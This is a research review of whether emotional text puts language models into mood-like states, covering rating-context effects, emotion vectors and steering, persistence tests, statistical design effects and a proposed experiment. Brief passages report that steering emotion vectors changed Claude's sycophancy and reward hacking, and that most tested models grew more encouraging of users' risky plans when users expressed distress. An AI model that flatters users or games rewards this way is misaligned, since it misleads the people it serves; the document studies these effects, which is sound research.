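Experiments on mood often use a feeling rating as the manipulation check. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports that such ratings changed greatly depending on which other ratings or events were in the model's context, without any emotional story.

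The models imagined winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a simple lottery, then rated how they would feel from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Nine chatbot models rated each outcome in a separate prompt. Two of them, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated outcomes with their own earlier ratings in view, and all together in one list. Marks and Vollberg ran each condition 30 times and fitted curves to the ratings:

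rating of a gain x = β × x^ρ

The rating for winning £1 is β, and ρ sets how the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, winning £10 feels ten times as good as winning £1. If ρ is close to 0, the two feel almost the same. The formula for losses has the same form, but with a minus sign and its own values of β and ρ.

For the two models that completed every condition, ρ was 0.16 to 0.20 when they rated outcomes alone, 0.34 to 0.56 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.87 to 0.98 in a list. The fitted curves give these ratings for Kimi K2.5:

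| What the model could see | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 18 | 29 | −15 | −23 |
| One outcome and its earlier ratings | 11 | 40 | −13 | −42 |
| All outcomes | 5 | 42 | −6 | −44 |

The model therefore rates losing £10 as almost twice as bad when it can see its earlier ratings. Those ratings let it spread its answers across the scale, whereas without them it has to decide what −23 means from general knowledge.

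In the list condition, the model also gave all its ratings at once instead of one at a time. The condition with earlier ratings kept the original format and still produced straighter curves, so the format cannot explain the whole change. Marks and Vollberg found the same progression when they repeated the experiment with rises and falls in a share price. GPT-5-nano's line in the list condition may be nearly straight partly because the model repeated the stated amount as its rating, but removing those ratings did not change the main conclusions.

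### What this means for manipulation checks

If a model rates its sadness before and after reading a sad story in the same conversation, it can use the first rating as a reference point for the second. Part of the difference between the ratings may then come from that comparison rather than from the story. Asking for each rating in a separate conversation would avoid this.

This result makes it risky to compare scores between experiments that present their questions differently. It does not explain GPT-4's much higher anxiety scores after trauma stories, because GPT-4 had no access to its earlier ratings.

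Rating each text separately may also be a poor way to measure how strong its emotional content is. For GPT-4o-mini, ρ was at most 0.03, so losing £12 would be rated as feeling only about 13% worse than losing £0.20. If mood ratings follow the same pattern, a mildly sad text and a devastating one could get almost the same score. Rating several texts together could instead exaggerate their differences, because the model might spread out its scores just to rank them.

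Pleasant and unpleasant ratings may not be comparable either. Eight of the nine chatbot models rated gains more intensely overall than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment rated them about equally. A happy text that raises a rating by 20 points may therefore have as strong an effect as a sad text that lowers it by 10. But all these ratings concern imagined feelings about money, so they may not apply to mood after a story.

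A manipulation check is also meant to help explain the model's later choices. Marks and Vollberg had models choose between gambles and sure amounts, then tested whether each model's feeling ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did. The ratings predicted choices better in only one condition of the lottery experiment, when Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier ratings and choices. Even there, the advantage disappeared when the money-based formula allowed preferences to differ between runs of the model.

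Ratings and choices may still be related. The choices mostly followed the average payoff, which left little for feelings to explain, and every choice involved a comparison, while the ratings were made in isolation. But a rise in reported sadness cannot be assumed to cause a later change in behaviour.

### Which effects of emotional text could this reproduce?

Earlier verdicts in a conversation could shift a model's later judgments from their no-text baseline, and the shift could be larger on uncertain items and larger after negative text than after positive text. It could also persist while the text stays in the context. Polarity, the balance of "yes" and "no" in the conversation, could therefore also explain the results of any experiment that relies on these patterns alone.

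The polarity explanation applies most directly when a model can still see its earlier judgments. In Fong and colleagues' experiment, for instance, a model answering a repeated question could see how it had explained the event before. A single trauma story contains no earlier judgments to follow or react against. Polarity could explain the story's effects only if unpleasant sentences work like a series of "no" answers, which Temkit did not test.

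Temkit also did not test whether the effect carries over to a different subject, since programs followed programs and meals followed meals. Explaining the shopping result would require a broader effect than the one found here. Even if that broader effect exists, a simple balance of positive and negative text would not explain why a depression disclosure made explanations more negative overall but slightly less negative towards the narrator.

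Polarity also cannot distinguish between emotions that are equally unpleasant. Suppose a model reads a sad text and an angry text of the same length, which readers rate as equally negative. It attributes the boss's tired face to a death in the family after the sad text, and to a night spent building a case against an employee after the angry one. Both explanations are negative, so a history of "no" answers would not explain why one followed sadness and the other anger. The difference could still come from arousal, or from the subjects and words of the two texts.

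## Emotion representations inside the model

If a model explains the boss's tired face differently after a sad text than after an angry one, it must represent some difference between the texts. Researchers can look for that difference in the model's internal activity, where they have found patterns that correspond to particular emotions. They can then strengthen or remove a pattern to see whether the model's answers change.

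To affect a model the way a mood affects a person, a story would have to activate one of these patterns. The pattern would then have to stay active until the model reached an unrelated question, and change the answer. There is good evidence that emotional text activates such patterns and that altering them can change what a model does. There is much less evidence that they stay active, and none of the experiments below tests the whole process, from a story to the answer to an unrelated ambiguous question.

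### Reading, adding and removing a direction

Experimenters usually find the pattern for an emotion by taking the model's average activity on emotional texts and subtracting its average activity on other texts, as in PsySET. The result is a vector, also called a direction. The emotional texts don't have to name the emotion. For example, one passage used to compute the valence vector in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) conveys contentment by describing simmering soup and a narrator who has nowhere to be before dark.

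With a vector v, an experimenter can measure how much of the emotion is present at each word:

reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖

As before, h is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The invented sadness vector from the PsySET example was (3, 4), with a length of 5, so an h of (5, 5) gives a reading of (15 + 20) / 5 = 7.

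The reading can be high after a sad text even if the model doesn't use this direction for anything. To test whether the model uses it, the experimenter has to change the activity directly and keep the text the same. Adding the vector raises the reading, while subtracting the part of h that lies along v sets the reading to zero. In the example, subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6).

If adding the sadness vector makes a model more likely to answer that the boss is about to fire you, the vector can influence how the model interprets the scene. But an experimenter can add far more of the vector than any story would. To show that a sad story has its effect through the vector, they would have to remove the vector after the model reads the story and find that the effect disappears.

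### 171 emotions in Claude

The most extensive study of these directions is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the method in detail. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. The emotions included "amused", "sleepy", "humiliated" and "desperate". The researchers averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral dialogues.

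The vectors differed most in valence, or how pleasant the emotions are. The dimension that best separated them accounted for about 27% of their variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. The next dimension accounted for about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

According to Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, changing the strength of these vectors affected Claude's tone and also its preferences, its sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and its reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended). By contrast, the raters in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* judged how positive and how coherent the steered text was. Their average positivity rating was 7.29 out of 10 after steering towards joy and 1.08 after steering towards anger, but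 these ratings give little evidence of how the model itself would judge anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues' result is the best evidence here that an emotion representation can influence behaviour on tasks that are not about emotion. However, the experimenters chose how strongly to steer the model, and a sad story may not change the representation as much. For example, suppose a story raised the sadness reading by 1, but behaviour changed only when steering raised it by 10. The sadness vector would then not explain any effect of the story.

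In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) objects that the evidence from Claude is mainly correlational and could reflect a text's topic rather than its valence. Calling the evidence mainly correlational is too strong, because it includes steering, which is an intervention. The concern about topic is partly right. Claude wrote about the same 100 topics for every emotion, so the choice of topic cannot explain the differences between the vectors, but the events within a topic can still differ. For example, a sad story about a kitchen is more likely to include a funeral than an amused one.

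Sofroniew and colleagues found representations that affect behaviour somewhat as emotions do, which they call "functional emotions". This claim is about what causes Claude's behaviour, and it leaves open whether Claude feels anything. A novelist needs a concept of grief to write a widow's lines, but she does not have to be grieving. The vectors also come from stories about fictional characters, so they may represent emotions that the model attributes to someone else.

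### What the directions respond to

Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-27B, a Google model trained only to predict text. Valence was again the main dimension, explaining 26.7% of the variation and correlating at 0.72 with people's ratings. Arousal appeared clearly only in some layers, and only when the analysis used the full set of emotions. A model can therefore learn a valence direction from predicting human writing, without being given an assistant's personality.

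Part of the direction comes from individual words. Before a model processes a sentence, it assigns each word a list of numbers that is the same in every context. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 between these lists and human ratings of valence. A sad reading could therefore partly reflect the same word associations that make sentence completion and word recall results hard to interpret.

An emotion vector can also respond to something narrower than the emotion it is named after. Hollowell ran ordinary documents through Gemma and recorded where each vector's reading was highest. For 16 fear-related vectors, the top passages overlapped so much that Hollowell compares the group to "a single racing-heart detector". The anxious texts in the stereotype experiment repeatedly mentioned racing hearts, so a high fear reading after one of them might only mean that the text mentioned a heartbeat.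 More than half of all 171 vectors had their highest reading on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a word such as "the". The surrounding passages were still usually emotional, so an average over a whole passage is more trustworthy than the reading at a single word.

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether models need emotion words to represent emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey an emotion only through events. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, with a man's photo and a small urn beside the untouched plate. Another 96 vignettes covered the same areas of life without the emotion. Keeman then trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

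| Task | Score with emotion words | Score without emotion words |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral? | not given | 1.00 |
| Which of eight emotions? | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

For the first task, the score is the chance that the classifier rates a random emotional text as more emotional than a random neutral one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly in all six models, and the separation appeared in the first 9% to 38% of their layers. The emotional vignettes were more vivid than the neutral ones, so Keeman also tested 24 neutral stories with just as much detail, and the classifier labelled none of them emotional.

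Experimenters could use this result to avoid a problem in Onysk and Huys, where the diaries shared words such as "hopeless" with the recall list. Stories like the one about the kitchen table would avoid that overlap, and models still represent them as emotional. But the classifier put joy and grief in the same category, so the signal it found is consistent with both the hypothetical model B, which gives more negative readings after any emotional text, and model C, whose answers follow the text's valence.

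Keeman also used activation patching, copying internal activity from texts with emotion words into models that were processing the vignettes. The patching counted as successful in all 17 pairs of texts that expressed different emotions and in seven of the eight pairs that expressed the same one. Keeman concludes that the copied activity carried a general signal that something emotional was happening, which helped the model name the vignette's own emotion. But Keeman defines success as an answer that moves towards the emotion of the copied text, so the result would mean that the specific emotion did transfer.

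### Good news and bad news at different depths

Venkatesh used patching to find which layers matter most for valence. The tests used three small models, one Llama and two Qwen, and 100 sets of three sentences (good, bad and neutral). In one set, the writer has just been accepted into a dream PhD programme, been rejected from it, or been sent an email about it. Venkatesh copied the activity from the good or bad version into the neutral version, one layer at a time, then measured how much more probable a next word like "congratulations" was than one like "noted" or "sorry".

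| Message | Moved the measure in the expected direction | Depth at which copying had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 79% to 92% of sentences | 53% to 66% of the way through the layers |
| Bad news | 86% to 95% of sentences | 14% to 27% of the way through the layers |

Venkatesh suggests two explanations for the difference in depth. The first is that it parallels people's faster reaction to threats. The second, simpler explanation is that early layers can pick out distinctive words such as "rejected" and "failed", whereas recognising good news takes more context. Vignettes like Keeman's could help decide between them. If the first explanation is right, bad news without any such words should still peak early.

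Steering worked well with the good-news vector. Adding it made the measure more positive for at least 92% of 50 neutral sentences, and subtracting it made the measure more negative for 70% to 84%. The bad-news vector had the opposite of the expected effect in the Llama model and little effect in the Qwen models. This failure matters because most experiments in this field try to induce a negative mood. Sofroniew and colleagues measured their vectors about two-thirds of the way through Claude. That is close to the depth at which good news had its largest effect in these small models, but far from the depth at which bad news did. A search for a sad state after a sad story should therefore also cover the early layers.

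### Information that is there but hardly used

Khan and colleagues found that they could read sentiment from eight emotion directions in two Qwen models, but that the models relied little on those directions to classify it. Activity along the directions was enough to sort tweets into positive and negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. When the researchers removed all eight directions and had the models classify tweets themselves, accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions and changed the activity by the same amount. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

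The models probably also represent sentiment in other directions. If removing a sadness direction did not change the effect of a sad story, the story might still be acting through another representation of sadness.

In their Study 1, Onysk and Huys looked for a representation of depression in Gemma2-9B, the model that had estimated people's questionnaire answers from their written accounts. They trained a smaller network to break the model's activity down into features, few of which are active at once, and to predict the writers' scores from those features. On accounts held back from training, the predictions for most items correlated with the real scores at about 0.6 or higher. They then adjusted the features to change the predicted score for one item by one standard deviation, and shifted Gemma's activity to match just before it produced its answer. For most items, this could move Gemma's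 answer towards either more severe or milder symptoms.

This shows that the features can influence Gemma's answers, but Gemma was rating the writer, not itself. A higher hopelessness score meant that it judged the writer to be more hopeless. The experimenters had also trained the features on the same questionnaire they used as the test, and they made the change at the last step before the answer. The change may have pushed Gemma towards a particular option without affecting how it would interpret an ambiguous late-night text message.

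Onysk and Huys also ran each participant's continuation of the diary from their mood experiment through Gemma and used the representation to measure how strongly the text expressed low mood. People whose continuations had higher readings also had larger drops in mood and more negative word recall. Based on the published t values, the readings accounted for about 14% of the variation in mood change and 3% of the variation in recall. But which diaries a person had heard accounted for slightly more, about 17% and 4%. The readings may therefore have predicted the changes only because people who heard hopeless diaries wrote hopeless continuations.

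### Does the representation last?

The evidence is mixed on how long these emotion representations last. Hollowell marked the words in ordinary documents where each vector's reading was in its top 10%. The marked words clustered in the emotional parts, and the text around them was unmarked. This suggests that the vectors track the emotion relevant at that point in the text rather than an earlier one. However, a weaker trace of the earlier emotion could have continued below the cut-off, and Hollowell chose the printed passages partly for how well they would print.

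Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to train a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotional state rather than a momentary emotion. Hollowell reports that the attempt failed. The highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content, and the experimenters concluded that the classifier had picked up accidental features of its training stories. This study, the most extensive of emotion in a language model, did not find a lasting state, although one could exist in a form that the classifier could not detect.

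In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) found a signal that lasted much longer, for hundreds of tokens. They gave Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B emotional messages in the style of Reddit posts and had them generate replies of up to 512 tokens. At points up to 400 tokens into the reply, they used a classifier to predict the user's expressed emotion from the model's activity. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

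Anger was the emotion that lasted, even though Qwen3-4B, with no special instructions, answered only 18% of angry messages angrily, compared with 81% of joyful messages joyfully. This does not fit well with one possible explanation, that the reply expresses the user's emotion and the classifier only needs to pick up its tone. Zhang and Zhong suggest that an assistant keeps up a calming or explanatory tone for longer after an angry message, whereas after a joyful one it briefly shares the user's pleasure and moves on. The classifier could then identify anger from the soothing language.

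Even without such clues, the model can use the user's message when it generates each new word. It could recompute the emotion each time instead of carrying a state forward, and the classifier's result would be the same. The replies were also about the emotional message, so the emotion was still relevant to them. If the user next asked an unrelated question, such as one about train times, and the anger signal stayed just as strong, that would be much better evidence of something like a mood.

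### The missing experiment

Williams proposes steering a model in a positive or negative direction at increasing strengths, having it interpret ambiguous items, and comparing its answers with its unsteered ones. This would show whether a valence direction can bias interpretation. To test whether emotional text produces the bias in the same way, the experimenter would have to start with a story, measure the valence direction while the model processes the passage about the tired boss, and then remove that direction. The figures below are invented.

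| Story before the scenario | Negative readings, activity unchanged | Sadness direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 32% | 31% | 32% |
| Sad | 48% | 34% | 47% |
| Shift | 16 points | 3 points | 15 points |

Here, 13 of the 16 points depend on the sadness direction. The result for the random direction shows that disturbing the model in general does not cause the loss.

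The measurements should also predict how much each sad story shifts the model's interpretations. Suppose readers rate 40 stories as equally sad, but some leave a higher sadness reading when the model reaches the boss. Those stories should lead to more negative interpretations. Comparing only sad stories would avoid the problem in the diary data, where the readings may only have reflected which group a person was in.

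The result also depends on when the experimenter removes the direction. If they remove it while the model processes the story, the model may no longer represent the story as sad. The shift would then disappear even if the model had been using the story as ordinary information, for example about the narrator's luck at work. Removing the direction only from the boss scenario onwards would test whether sadness was still active while the model processed something unrelated.

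A positive result would still have more than one interpretation. As Williams points out, human writing often describes how people in a bad mood judge things, so a model could be imitating a gloomy character who expects to be fired. It might use the sadness direction to do this.

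## Weaknesses of the designs and what a stronger test needs

Removing a sadness direction can explain a shift in a model's answers only if sad text caused the shift. The experiments often leave that uncertain, and the same few faults recur.

### Comparisons and outcomes

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) put anxious texts before stereotype questions. The table compares their experiment with the other main ones.

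| Experiment | Unemotional comparison | Pleasant condition | What the experimenters scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | Encyclopedia-style passages, or no text | Only in the 2023 version | Whether the model named a person |
| Ben-Zion and colleagues, trauma narratives | A text about legislatures, or no text | None | Answers to an anxiety questionnaire |
| Ben-Zion and colleagues, shopping | The basket chosen before the story | None | Nutritional quality |
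| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | None for the emotional answers | Instructed joy | Emotion of the answer or chosen words |
| Fong and colleagues | No disclosure | None | Whether explanations were negative |
| Narayan and colleagues | The same patient's account without the fear | None | Recommended treatment |
| Ho and colleagues | No scene | Happy scenes | Cards chosen |

Narayan and colleagues matched their texts most closely, with two accounts that differ only in the patient's fear. In the other experiments, the emotional text also differs from the comparison text in length, subject or style, or there is no comparison text. Four of the seven experiments have no pleasant condition, so any shift in their results could be a response to emotional text in general.

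Only Fong and colleagues scored whether the model's explanations of an ambiguous event were negative, and in their experiment the user was the one in distress. The stereotype questions test interpretation less directly because, in the revised version, Coda-Forno and colleagues count an answer as biased if the model names either person. "The grandson" counts as much as "the grandfather", so the score measures how often a model guesses, regardless of which person it picks.

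In the revised version's manipulation check, anxious text did not raise the anxiety score above its level with no text in two of the six models, GPT-3 and Falcon-40B. GPT-3 averaged 3.14 out of 4 with no text and 3.09 after anxious text. The article gives scores as averages from 1 to 4, and the regression may have used the same scale. If it did, only a very strong anxious text would increase guessing more than a neutral passage would.

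Where the scores did rise, the questionnaire partly overlapped with the anxious texts, so the models may only have been giving answers consistent with those texts. The trauma narratives have the same problem.

### Demand effects, materials and models

The demand effect is most obvious in PsySET, because its instructions name the emotion the model should express. But a model may also infer the expected result without being told. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tested whether language models share people's illusions about how long events last. In one set of questions, Qwen3-32B's written reasoning referred to psychological research or named a theory in 38.6% of answers, although the prompt never asked for this. Those answers matched the expected illusion 80.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the others, so recognising the research apparently made little difference there. It could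 matter more when a model gets a sad story followed by a well-known test of depressed mood.

In several experiments, language models produced the materials or the scores. GPT models wrote the anxious texts for Coda-Forno and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues had each model write its own scenes and then rate them. A model with an unusual concept of sadness could write unusual scenes and still rate them as sad. GPT-4o labelled the emotions in PsySET, and Fong and colleagues' grader was given the user's disclosure along with the reply it was grading.

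A test can also be unreliable if its questions were in the model's training data. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected this of the stereotype questions, and OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-4 technical report that they had accidentally been included in that model's training set. The AST-D scenarios have been public since 2011, so they may be in training data too.

Many of the models tested were old or small, which also limits the results. Some of the older ones could hardly have shown an effect. For example, Falcon-40B gave biased answers to 95% of the stereotype questions with no text before them, so anxious text could hardly have raised that rate.

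### Why thousands of answers are not thousands of observations

Suppose an experimenter puts each of 40 anxious texts before each of 150 ambiguous items, the same numbers of anxious texts and questions that Coda-Forno and colleagues used. This gives 6,000 answers per model. But if one text mentions a courtroom, it might push all 150 of its answers towards blame. Those answers are good evidence about that text but much weaker evidence about anxious texts in general.

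Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of answers per text (150), and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between texts. The ICC is 0 if two answers after the same text are no more alike than answers after different texts, and 1 if the text alone determines the answer. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

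With an invented ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.05 = 8.45, so the 6,000 answers give about as much information as 6,000 / 8.45, or about 710, independent answers.

| ICC | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 2,410 |
| 0.05 | 8.45 | 710 |
| 0.20 | 30.8 | 195 |
| 1 | 150 | 40 |

If 30% of the answers are negative, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points for 6,000 independent answers but 3.4 points for 710. Adding items hardly reduces it. Doubling the number of items from 150 to 300 would give 12,000 answers, equivalent to about 750 independent ones. Doubling the number of texts to 80 instead would also give 12,000 answers, but these would be equivalent to about 1,420 independent ones. Repeating the same request at a temperature of zero adds almost no information.

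Answers to the same item also resemble each other. This matters less for comparing anxious with neutral texts, because every item appears after both. An item that always gets negative answers raises both percentages equally, unless emotional text affects some items more than others. Differences between individual texts do not cancel out this way, because each text belongs to only one condition.

Coda-Forno and colleagues' regression allowed the effects to differ between models, but not between texts or questions, so its p-values are probably too small. The problem is worse for the neutral condition, which had only ten texts. If answers following the same text had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the condition's 1,500 answers per model would provide about as much information as 180 independent answers.

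In the chutapp experiment on earlier verdicts, the measured ICC for test items was 0.066, with about 133 scores per item. This gives a design effect of 9.7, so the experiment's 8,387 scores carried about as much information as 860 independent ones.

### Graded doses and matched text

In *StressPrompt*, an early attempt to grade emotional text by human ratings, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 prompts based on psychological theories of stress. Twenty people rated how stressful each prompt was from 1 to 10, and their ratings agreed closely. The researchers rounded each prompt's average rating to get its stress level, then gave the prompts to seven models as system instructions before standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills.

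Shen and colleagues conclude that the models did best under moderate stress, as people often do. Their results for two models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, are less clear:

| Model | Ordinary instruction | Stress level 1 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.1% | 27.5% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 70.3% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 70.1% |

Llama-3-8B improved greatly between levels 1 and 5. Its score then fell 3 points by level 10, a small drop given that scores for different prompts at that level had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Guessing would score 25% on four-option questions, so the low scores may partly reflect answers in the wrong format rather than missing knowledge. Phi-3-mini hardly changed.

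Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model interprets events negatively. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) similarly found that fixed emotional openings usually caused only small average changes in accuracy, which varied with the task, model and emotion. A test of interpretation could borrow *StressPrompt*'s method of having people grade the texts.

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example of matched neutral text. In the experiment, users announced risky plans, such as leaving a job to write full time with about 500 followers and six months of savings. Some users gave the facts in one message, some spread them over several turns, and some spread them over the same number of turns while also expressing distress. An automatic judge, given only the replies, scored how strongly they encouraged the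 plan, from 0 to 100.

The average score was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the unemotional conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. Comparing the distressed conversation with the single message would have given a difference of 19.3 points, but a third of that (6.4 points) also appeared in the unemotional conversation. Five of the six models, all but Claude Opus 4.8, became significantly more encouraging when the user was distressed.

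A negative mood should make a model expect the plan to fail, so the increase in encouragement fits better with the model accommodating the user. The conversations with and without distress were not perfectly matched, because adding distress presumably also added words. The 324 conversations came from only three scenarios. Encouragement rose in all three, but even if distress made no difference, all three would shift in the same direction by chance one time in four.

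### Delays and filler

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how long an emotional disclosure affects a model. A language model played users whose messages became more and more personal until they disclosed something vulnerable, such as a fear of being exposed as a fraud. The users then returned to practical matters for four turns. In the comparison conversations, they discussed only practical matters.

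Right after the disclosures, the two kinds of conversation differed significantly in 38 combinations of model and behaviour, such as how readily GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the user's view of events. Four turns later, 30 of these differences were still detectable, and the median effect was 58% of its original size. Some of this drop would probably have appeared even if the effects had not faded, because the experimenters followed only differences that were significant at the start. Differences selected this way tend to be overestimated at first and to look smaller when measured again.

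One of their examples shows why a lasting effect need not resemble a mood. A user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then spent several turns on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user mentioned looking for a project rubric, the model advised stopping if the search set off another attack. The model was using what the user had said earlier, as a considerate friend might.

Kwok and colleagues' results also suggest that a stronger test should vary the strength and amount of emotional text separately. Changing only the depth of the most personal disclosure made a significant difference in 13 of 832 comparisons, while changing both depth and the number of personal turns did so in 85 of 416. They could not tell whether depth, duration or recency caused the larger effect, and they did not test a new conversation.

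*Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) instructed models to take on emotions and had them chat for 20 rounds. When an angry agent talked to a neutral one, the angry agent's messages became less unpleasant and slightly calmer in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The anger may have faded as the chat moved further from the instruction, but the agent may also have been responding to its partner's calm replies.

Temkit revised the chutapp experiment to test the effect of filler alone. Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts on code with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, then had two small models judge the same 21 pieces of code.

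| Text before the code | Average score, GPT-4.1 Nano | Average score, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 balanced verdicts | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| 50 factual questions and answers | −0.05 | −0.18 |

Factual filler changed the judgments much less than verdicts did, and in GPT-4.1 Nano its effect was not significant. A delay test should therefore use filler that contains no verdicts, with the same amount in every condition.

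These figures also provide the comparison missing from the test of five "no" verdicts among 45 balanced ones. With 50 balanced verdicts, the average score for the two models was about −0.375, which is in the middle of that test's range, so the five "no" verdicts may have had no effect.

### A stronger experiment

A better test would start with 80 everyday episodes written by people, half about work and half about neighbours. Each episode would have a negative, a neutral and a positive version of equal length. For example, a warehouse worker opens a letter from head office and learns that he has lost his job, that his locker is moving to another floor, or that he has got the promotion he wanted.

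The ambiguous items would cover the same two subjects, with 150 on each. One item might involve the tired boss, and another a neighbour who stops talking when you enter the courtyard. Each text would precede items on both subjects, so it would be related to half of the items and unrelated to the other half. Any difference between related and unrelated items then couldn't be due to differences between the texts.

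The number of texts needed depends on the design effect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in negative readings from 30% to 35% requires the equivalent of about 1,370 independent answers per condition. At an ICC of 0.05, 150 answers after one text provide as much information as about 18 independent answers, so each condition would need about 77 texts. Writing the versions in matched sets should improve precision further.

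For each item, the model would judge whether four sentences were plausible: a negative reading, a positive reading, a gloomy foil and a cheerful foil. It would accept each one by answering "yes", so a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" would affect all four. The texts shown before the items would contain no verdicts or series of yes-or-no answers.

The model would also explain some items in its own words. Someone would then remove any mention of the induction text from the explanations, because a reply that begins with condolences would reveal which text came before it. People who had not seen that text would rate how negative each explanation was.

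A test of dose would use several versions of the same bad news, and a separate group of people would rate how bad the news is in each. The warehouse worker might lose an afternoon's pay, a month's pay or his job. Because the subject stays the same, a change of subject could not explain a larger shift after worse news, as it could with the graded anxious texts. Other versions would describe the same event at greater length, to separate the effect of length from the effect of severity.

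To test how long the effect lasts, the experimenter would put 0, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 words of factual filler between the story and the item. Matching conversations would have the same filler before the story, so that the total length is equal and only the distance between the story and the item differs.

The last duration test would use a new conversation without the story, where the effect should disappear. If it did not, the experimenter should check for stored memory of the earlier chat or for leakage, such as a program accidentally resending the old conversation.

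A test of carry-over would include some items that share neither a topic nor any important words with the story. Its stories would convey emotion through events alone, as Keeman's vignettes do. *The Machine's Internal Clock* reports a similar check, in which removing cue words left most of the illusions largely unchanged. By that paper's reasoning, if an effect remains after the rewording, matching cue words cannot explain it, but if it shrinks, the new wording may just have weakened the manipulation.

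### What each explanation predicts

Two further changes would help separate the explanations. First, the user would present the story as their own experience in some conversations, and as a stranger's text to be checked for spelling in others. Second, some conversations would include an instruction after the story that the narrator's part is over and the model should answer as itself. The table shows the expected results for a sad story.

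| Test | Mood-like state | Word association | Role-play | Adaptation to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's story, unrelated item | More negative readings | Little or no shift | A shift only if the model continues as the narrator | No shift |
| Same story, told as the user's own | About the same shift | About the same result | About the same result | A new shift, perhaps towards reassurance |
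| Instruction to answer as itself | Shift remains | Any shift remains | Shift disappears | Any shift remains |
| Gloomy foils | No more acceptable than before | More acceptable | No more acceptable than before | No more acceptable than before |
| Worse event, same emotional vocabulary | Larger shift | Little change | Larger shift if the narrator seems sadder | Depends on what the user now seems to need |

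If a model has a mood-like state, it should give fewer negative readings after a happy story than after the neutral version. That result would rule out the possibility that any emotional text makes readings more negative, but it wouldn't identify the cause, because word association and role-play could also produce it.

The filler test does not clearly separate these explanations. A mood-like state could fade or persist, and a model could keep playing the narrator for as long as the story stayed in its context. Adaptation to the user should also persist, because the user is still the same person 3,000 words later. But if the effect faded only when the filler came after the story, that would show that distance from the story mattered, rather than the total amount of text.

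Role-play is the hardest explanation to exclude. A model might answer as the gloomy narrator without being told to. Telling it to answer as itself might stop the role-play, but it might also suppress a mood-like state, much as people can sometimes set their feelings aside when asked. A shift that persisted despite this instruction would therefore make role-play less likely, but its disappearance would leave both explanations possible.
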